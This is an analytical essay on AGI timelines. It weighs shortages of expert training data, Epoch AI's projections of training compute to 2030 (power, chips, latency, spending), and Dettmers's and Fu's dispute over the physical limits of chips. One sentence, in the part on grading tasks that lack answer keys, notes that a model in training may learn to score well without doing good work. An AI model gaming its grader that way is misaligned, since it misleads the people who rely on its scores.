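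Developers are paying for expertise. According to 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the data supplier Snorkel AI increased its revenue 18-fold in a year. In one of its projects with a New York cancer hospital, clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records and labelled 3,200 records to test and refine them. The resulting model identified a type of breast cancer with 93% accuracy. A few specialists could produce a useful dataset for one narrow decision, but a hospital makes thousands of different kinds of decision, and many have no agreed right answer to use as a label.

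### Why people need so much less data

The strongest argument for a lasting data shortage starts from the fact that AI models need far more data than people do to learn. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Qwen 3's dataset contains about 27 trillion, or 270,000 times as many. Transformer makes the same comparison for driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed.

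If models need that many examples of everything, they will learn the tasks with the fewest examples last. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues that these tasks include much of AI research. Researchers learn from experience which experiments are worth running and how to manage a very large computing cluster, and they rarely write this down. Some of the data cannot exist yet. Nobody has many examples showing which decisions today will keep a company successful for twenty years, and no simulation can supply the answers because nobody knows them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field.

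Yann LeCun, himself a sceptic of language models, points out that children learn mainly from the physical world and not from trillions of words. This complicates comparisons of how much data children and models need, because a child also has years of sight, sound and touch to learn from. A teenager in a driving lesson already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. The fair comparison is between that teenager and a trained model given a new task. Such models can often learn from a few examples in a prompt, or from playing an unfamiliar game, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

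Sensory experience can't be the whole explanation, though. People born blind receive far less of it and still learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else. Evolution has presumably given the brain a better learning method or starting point than any that developers have found.

Tom Davidson, an optimist whose model of AI progress extended Cotra's, argues that human learning proves a much more efficient method is possible, and that automated researchers would probably find it quickly. He thinks an AI that had learned how to learn could then pick up law or medicine from a modest number of examples. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use about 20% of their computation to generate more.

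Human brains show that such a method is possible, but not when anyone will find it. Davidson's argument is also partly circular, because it relies on automated researchers to discover efficient learning, and Reed doubts that anyone can train good enough researchers without it. This is not a problem if partly automated research is enough, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports suggest that AI already speeds up some of the work. Reed would answer that such systems will be worst at finding a new paradigm.

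The measurements so far partly support both sides. METR found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgment, which is what a data shortage would produce. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents on its longer research tasks more than doubled between March and October 2026, and much of that work has no simple answer key. Some skill therefore carries over from checkable tasks to others, or developers are finding ways to grade the others. For example, language models can grade a report against an expert's list of criteria, though a model in training may learn to score well without doing good work.

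The supply of public text is not a strong objection to forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and it did not expect a run that large before 2028. Reed's objection applies sooner, because developers already lack expert data. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays could lengthen the transition from automated AI research to much broader abilities by several years. That would hardly affect a forecast of an Automated Coder, since code is easy to check, but it could move a forecast of AGI from 2028 into the 2030s. The size of the delay is Reed's guess, and nobody has yet estimated the supply of expert knowledge the way Villalobos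 and colleagues estimated the supply of web pages.

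## Whether training compute can keep growing to 2030

Even with enough data, a developer needs chips, electricity and time to train a model. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that these would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, or 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Since then, chip production has kept up with the study's assumptions, and the power supply for AI has grown much faster than assumed. Growth in training compute will probably still slow around 2030 because of the cost, but the slowdown matters mainly to people who expect AGI in the 2030s or later.

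The study tests whether training compute will keep growing about as fast as it has so far, as many timeline claims assume. It does not define AGI or predict when AGI will arrive.

### The trend and the four limits

Epoch AI found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes

log 10,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 6.6 years

Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released in 2019, and the researchers thought another increase of that size might bring an equally large advance. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2028.

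The researchers estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data would exist in 2030, how much of each a single developer could use, and how large a training run that amount would support. The fourth limit, latency, is the minimum time training takes, regardless of how many chips a developer has. Most inputs were ranges, so each result is an 80% interval.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
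|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Training runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that most developers were using in 2024. The researchers estimated that the limits together would allow a training run of at most about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

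### Power

To estimate how much power the run would need, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but the researchers expected three changes to reduce the power it needed. More efficient chips would cut it by a factor of four, and calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve it. Training for three times as long would spread the same work over more days. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24:

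27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

US data centres had about 40 GW of power capacity. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030, and ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that. The largest AI company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

That is only slightly more than the 6 GW required, and the 80% interval extends down to 2 GW. The geometric midpoint of the corresponding range of training runs is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size projected from the trend. If the median is close to that midpoint, there was about an even chance that power would fall short, so the study's description of the run as "likely" feasible seems a little too confident. But a shortage need not cause a long delay. Even at the bottom of the range, the largest run would be a tenth of the projected size, which is about 20 months behind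 the trend at fourfold annual growth.

A training run that needs more power than one site can supply has to use several. The sites must exchange updates after every batch of training data, which requires high-bandwidth links between them. The researchers concluded that developers could provide this bandwidth by laying more fibre, at a modest cost compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the run would require.

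### Chips

Sixteen million H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months if each ran at 40% of its peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The researchers rounded the number of chips up to 20 million. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. It had between 1.5 million and 3.5 million at the start of 2024.

The scarce steps in making AI processors were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the production of the fast memory itself. Silicon was not the main obstacle, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 would take up only about 5% of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. From the manufacturers' plans, the researchers projected that annual production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that each year's processors would be 44% faster than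 the previous year's. In the median case, a single developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### The latency wall

More chips and power cannot shorten training indefinitely, because some of its steps have to happen one after another.

1. The developer divides the training data into batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters. The next batch needs the adjusted parameters, so it cannot start until the previous one has finished.
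2. Within a batch, backpropagation has to go through the model's layers in order and then back in reverse. Each layer takes about four large matrix multiplications in each direction, or eight in total.
3. Many chips can share a multiplication, but it still takes a minimum time. A chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to carry out even a small one, and the chips in one server need about 9 more to combine their results. Eight multiplications therefore take at least 110 microseconds per layer. When the chips are spread over many servers, this rises to about 400 microseconds.

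The shortest possible training time is therefore

time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Latency would not prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of this size has about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. With 60 million tokens per batch, rumoured to be the largest size used for GPT-4, there are about 14 million batches. If developers keep making larger models deeper at the rate DeepMind did with Chinchilla, the model has about 400 layers. At 400 microseconds per layer, each batch takes at least 0.16 seconds and the whole run at least 26 days, which is less than the months the run would take anyway.

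A larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so ten times as much training compute makes the minimum training time about four times as long. At 400 microseconds per layer, the largest run that fits into nine months is about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Developers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, but beyond a critical batch size, extra examples hardly improve the adjustment, so the model needs almost as many batches as before. The range in the table assumes that this critical size grows as models get larger, which nobody has established. The researchers also warned that their latencies might be too low for multiplications of intermediate size. If the fourfold trend continues, training runs would reach the bottom of the range in late 2031. Developers could postpone the problem with bigger servers or different network layouts.

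### The study's assumptions in 2026

The power estimate was much too low. Using forecasts from utilities and analysts, the researchers expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US. If power is divided the same way, US sites had over 20 GW, more than two thirds of what the researchers expected for 2030.

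In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November, the record holder was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It has about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the record keeps doubling at that rate, a single site would pass 6 GW around the end of 2028.

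Two years is a short record to extrapolate from, but the sites companies have announced suggest that growth could continue. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Under the 2024 study's assumptions, these could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, somewhat ahead of the trend of fourfold annual growth. The site could be delayed, however, and Meta would have to devote all of it to one training run to reach that figure.

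The chip forecast has held up well. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The study's figures for the number and speed of new processors imply growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the total would pass 100 million in late 2027.

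There is much less evidence about the training runs themselves. Grok 4, released in July 2025 and still the largest run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly what we would expect if compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4. GPT-5 came out a month later and used only about a tenth as much training compute as Grok 4, according to the estimate cited in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*.

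A shortage of chips does not explain GPT-5's smaller run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024. At the speed the study assumes, together they could have completed the run in about two days. OpenAI evidently preferred to use its computing power for other things, such as experiments and serving users.

Outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute was used to train closed models released since then. If the fourfold trend held, a training run in November 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The New Carlisle site could do that in about two months, but no public estimate shows whether anyone has. The study was right that companies would be able to buy the chips and power, but outsiders can't tell whether training runs have kept growing with them.

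### The frontier developers' share

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's supply. This was possible because frontier developers still used a fairly small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The share is probably still less than half with xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta included. Other uses include recommending videos, generating images and running smaller companies' models.

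This room for expansion will not last long. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's October figures, they reach 80% in three years, around the end of 2028. After that, they can grow little faster than the supply.

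Even then, one company could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, since it would need only a few percent of the chips that would exist by then. But the company's total computing power, including what it uses for research, would grow more slowly than before.

### Spending, lead times and the grid

The world's chip supply cannot keep growing at the present rate for long without an extraordinary increase in spending. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer expand their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require this spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

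Investors have been willing to pay so far. The 2024 study suggested that developers would keep scaling if models such as GPT-5 earned over $20 billion in their first year. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion in the first quarter. In August, an Epoch AI analysis of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But by then the largest data-centre owners were on course to spend more on equipment than their businesses brought in, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing and investors' confidence.

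A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still be possible if spending stopped growing. Suppose the capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold in 2026, spending then stays flat, and chips continue to become 30% more cost-effective each year. The world's stock would still grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 225 million at the end of 2029. The run would need about 20 million, or 9% of the total, which is below the 26% that the 2024 study assumed one company could use. By then, however, the stock would be growing by only about 50% a year.

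Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho gave another reason to expect a slowdown in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argued that investors do not commit a thousand times as much money at once. Investors pay for a larger system, wait to see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next one. Larger systems take longer to build, so the wait gets longer each time:

| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to do | Time required |
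|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait for that computing power. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Because of the longer waits, they expected it to reach that value around 2035.

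Data centres have been quicker to build than this argument suggests. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less. Investors have also committed money to new sites long before the previous ones had earned back their cost. The argument is stronger for chip factories, because companies would have to decide by about 2026 to build a factory that supplies chips in 2030. Edelman and Ho also noted that training runs could keep growing for a year or two after growth in total computing power slowed, if developers devoted a larger share of that power to training.

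Grid connections can take even longer. The 2024 study reported that new transmission lines typically take about ten years, that new power plants had recently waited five years on average to connect, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. But developers of the largest projects increasingly avoid the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that they intend to build and run their own power supply for the biggest AI sites. This is expensive but not prohibitively so, since the 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

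### Progress without larger training runs

Slower growth in training compute may not slow AI progress by the same amount, because models can also improve by computing for longer before they answer, as GPT-5 did. Hardware for this kind of computation is improving faster than raw computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Running agents depends heavily on how quickly chips can access memory and communicate with one another, and newer chips are much better at both. These improvements should also help reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts at each task.

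Better algorithms can partly replace computing power, and a chip shortage would give developers more reason to look for them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. But finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also need chips. How much a slowdown in compute growth matters therefore depends on whether AI research is limited by chips or by the supply of good researchers.

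### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that AI research is limited by a shortage of chips. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. That efficiency improves at a rate that depends on how much computing power goes into experiments, and extra researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference. The model therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI rapidly without additional chips.

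Time horizons and OpenAI's research computing both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. Combined with the model, this gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If training compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its exponential growth rate halves. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months.

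To test the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the rule is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and it roughly did over about four orders of magnitude. However, the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

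Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. Under that projection, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The more demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after growth slows.

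The delays also depend on whether the line really flattens. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. These figures are very uncertain, since a slight bend in the data can change them this much.

Part of the forecast is already out of date because it used the old doubling time of seven months, and time horizons now double roughly every four. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the faster trend reaches a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown begins after that, so the four-year delay would no longer apply to this milestone. Later milestones, and the same milestone at higher reliability, could still be delayed.

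The faster doubling is also a problem for the rule. If horizons grew strictly in proportion to computing power, the exponential growth rate of compute would have had to rise by about 75%, and Epoch AI's figures show no such increase. Something else must have contributed, perhaps reinforcement learning, longer computation before each answer, or AI systems speeding up research. A single large gain from new methods could explain the change and still leave the rule useful for the future. But if AI systems are speeding up research, the model leaves out a cause that may become more important each year.

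When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this calculation assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. A company with automated researchers could run thousands of additional copies, and the AI Futures Project expects that to speed up progress considerably. These researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and nobody has yet measured how much they could achieve with a fixed supply.

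Limits on computing power are a weak objection to forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028, because much of the necessary capacity already exists or is under construction. They matter more if AGI has not arrived by about 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year for another twenty years, it would increase by a factor of a trillion, which no plausible amount of spending could pay for. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 should therefore assume that training compute will grow much more slowly for most of the time until then, and that each year in the 2030s and 2040s is less likely to bring AGI than if the present pace continued.

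## The physical limits of chips

Projections of training compute to 2030 assume both better chips and more of them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that chips have essentially stopped improving and that there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Dan Fu, who develops software for AI chips, replied within a week that developers use only a fraction of their existing chips' computing power. Dettmers is right that moving data is a central difficulty, but price data do not show the peak his argument depends on, and present chip technology may have room to become about 200 times more energy-efficient.

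### Dettmers's argument

A chip's arithmetic units can work only on numbers that are right next to them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and Dettmers holds that the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small memory on the processor that keeps data near the arithmetic units. Processors have several levels of cache built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He writes that a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply the data, so these would be "useless FLOPS". He also worried about data movement in his 2015 essay on the brain.

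He thinks better network designs will not help much because the transformer is already close to the physical optimum. It combines a simple way to compute on nearby information with a simple way to fetch distant information.

Dettmers also claims that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal improvement requires several times as much as the last. He reasons that resources interfere with one another when concentrated in one place, and that most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones. He cites particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mainly ruled out theories.

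Cheaper chips used to offset this rising cost. According to Dettmers, that ended around 2018, when performance per dollar peaked. Chipmakers have since relied on features that they can add only once:

- 16-bit arithmetic
- Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices
- high-bandwidth memory
- hardware that copies data while the chip computes
- 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic

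He expects only modest gains from better memory and packaging. Engineers can still improve how chips work together in a rack, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, scaling would need exponentially growing budgets and soon become physically infeasible.

Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He also argues that most of the unsolved tasks in robotics, such as folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, are not worth automating. But nursing and construction are also physical work, and people pay a great deal for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical work, so slow progress in robotics would not count against forecasts that use it.

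### The energy cost of moving data

Measured energy use supports the first part of this argument. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical values of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip, and about 5 for reading one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation.

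Chips avoid most of this energy use by reusing each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations, but the chip reads only two million numbers from memory and writes one million back. By the figures above, the arithmetic takes 0.3 millijoules and memory access takes 0.24, not counting data movement within the chip.

Training consists largely of such multiplications, but generating text uses the chip much less efficiently. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read every parameter of a standard model from memory, and it uses each one for only two operations. An H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Since a 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes, the chip performs only one operation per byte read, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving 100 users at once lets the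 chip use each parameter 100 times per read, which raises utilisation to at most about a third. The real figure is lower because the chip must also read separate stored data for each user's conversation.

### Fu's reply

Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is vice-president of kernels at Together AI. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. Together AI rents out computing power and runs models for customers, so it benefits if people believe that better software can get much more from existing chips.

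Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's reply. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu expects large gains from designing software and hardware together, and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained 2025 models on older hardware and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

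DeepSeek published enough detail to check the first figure. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company used 2.66 million chip-hours, and each chip has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 17%

The same run would score about 35% against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, so utilisation depends partly on the choice of peak.

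The problem Dettmers describes also partly causes low utilisation, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. Fu's percentages do not show how much of that waiting software can remove, but his earlier work suggests that it can be a lot. In 2022 he and several colleagues published FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks small enough for a chip's fast memory instead of repeatedly sending a large table of intermediate results to main memory and back. It gives the same results and made training GPT-2 up to three times faster by moving far fewer bits, without making each bit any easier to move.

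Still, a developer who starts at 20% utilisation can gain at most a factor of five by reaching 100%. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that gain equals about 14 months of growth. The unused speed Fu points to is therefore a one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes.

Fu's expectation about 4-bit training has held up fairly well. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so developers give small groups of numbers their own scale factors, which stretch those values over the range each group needs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that Nvidia's version of this method supports both training and running large models at close to 16-bit accuracy. They work for Nvidia, which sells the chips. But low precision is also used outside laboratory tests. DeepSeek has released its large V4 Pro model with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters, according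 to SemiAnalysis.

As Dettmers says, precision can't be reduced much below four bits. Lower precision also reduces the energy used for arithmetic by a larger factor than the energy used to move data. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by a factor of 16. The energy needed to move the number falls only by a factor of four.

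The two men disagree less about how useful current AI is. In January 2026 they appeared together on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where, according to its description, they came to agree that AI's impact comes from being useful and widely adopted. In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers (2026) urges readers to learn to work with agents, although he found that he answered his own email faster without them.

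### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states before the erasure and only one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain what the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

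E = k × T × ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, here 300 kelvins, or about room temperature.

An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use about 240,000 times the minimum.

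Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results. Nobody has built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones, but today's chips are so far from Landauer's limit that it doesn't matter for AGI forecasts whether anyone does.

### How much efficiency is left

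Ho and colleagues looked for a more practical limit. They studied CMOS, the technology used in nearly all processors, and assumed that chips would go on losing the energy stored in their transistors and wires as heat. The energy for one operation is then

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. The second is the energy used to charge wires, where C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L their average length, N the number charged and V the voltage.

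A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at once. The researchers therefore took 30 switches as the minimum and allowed up to 3,000 for control circuits and other overheads. Each switch needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy, because random heat would otherwise corrupt the result. They chose similar ranges for the wires, then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. At the midpoints of the ranges, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors.

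The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the past rate of improvement. If that rate continued from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the low estimate of the efficiency limit in 2033, the central one in about 2038 and the high one in the early 2040s. Even the earliest date is several years after the forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028.

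Progress could stop sooner, however. Ho and colleagues made their limit optimistic by counting only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaving out trips to main memory, which are central to Dettmers's argument. Manufacturers may also not reach the physical limit. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects that by 2037 the spacing of transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres, voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, and capacitance will not fall. Those changes would reduce the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of only about 1.7. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, through more specialised circuits or lower precision. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes some possible ways around the limit, such as optical links and memory that does its own computing.

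For now, electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years would use about $3,000 worth of power. Even if chips were free, computation would be only about 11 times cheaper unless they also used less energy.

### Chip performance since 2018

The performance per dollar of AI chips rose between 2023 and 2025, so the claim that it peaked around 2018 is wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips bought in early 2023 provided 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, and those bought at the end of 2025 about 1.4 × 10¹². The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Counting bit-operations weights each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise the figure.

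The improvement over 2018 itself is smaller but still clear. Nvidia's leading chip that year, the V100, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory. It reached about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000. Five years later, the H100 was eight times as fast at the same precision for three times the price. That is 2.6 times the performance per dollar, a gain of about 21% a year before adjusting for inflation.

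Dettmers is closer to the truth about where the larger gains came from. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had grown about 20% a year, with further improvements from Tensor Cores and lower precision. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the underlying growth at 36% a year. So chips have kept improving without the special features, but more slowly. It is also hard to know when one-off gains have run out. Chipmakers introduced Tensor Cores in 2017 and 4-bit arithmetic for AI several years later, so anyone who said between the two that no more such gains were coming would have been wrong.

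These price data have a weakness that favours Dettmers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that its figures show theoretical peak speed and leave out electricity and cooling. A chip that spent all its time waiting for memory would score just as well. The capacity for running AI agents is a better test because it depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI found that by late 2026 this capacity was growing much faster than raw computing capacity. New hardware was therefore improving quickly on memory, which Dettmers saw as the main obstacle, although he had allowed for better memory and a few more years of improvement in racks.

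The evidence on energy efficiency is less encouraging. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, performs 16-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast and reads memory about 2.4 times as fast, but draws 1.4 times the power. Its arithmetic is thus about 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100's, while the earlier trend would have given almost 2 times over the roughly two years between them. One generation is not enough to establish a slowdown. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it cannot be used to test the claim that the chips of that year were the last to bring a significant improvement.

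### Whether progress needs exponential resources

DeepMind's scaling law supports Dettmers if progress is measured by a model's error, since halving the avoidable part of that error takes about 90 times as much compute. But METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has grown exponentially while computing power grew exponentially. Whether progress is linear therefore depends on the measure, and nobody knows which of these two is better for measuring progress towards AGI.

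His history of costs is also doubtful. He writes that better chips used to cancel out the exponential demand for computation, leaving costs roughly linear. But each year, training compute has grown about fourfold while chips have become only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as cost-effective. Developers got most of the growth by spending more and training for longer. If chips stopped improving and the other trends continued, compute would still grow about 2.9-fold a year, which is about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale.

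*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Better chips could account for a factor of about 1.5, and the rest would come from better algorithms, smaller models and competition between suppliers. The paper adds that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, which supports Dettmers's point that reaching a new level is expensive.

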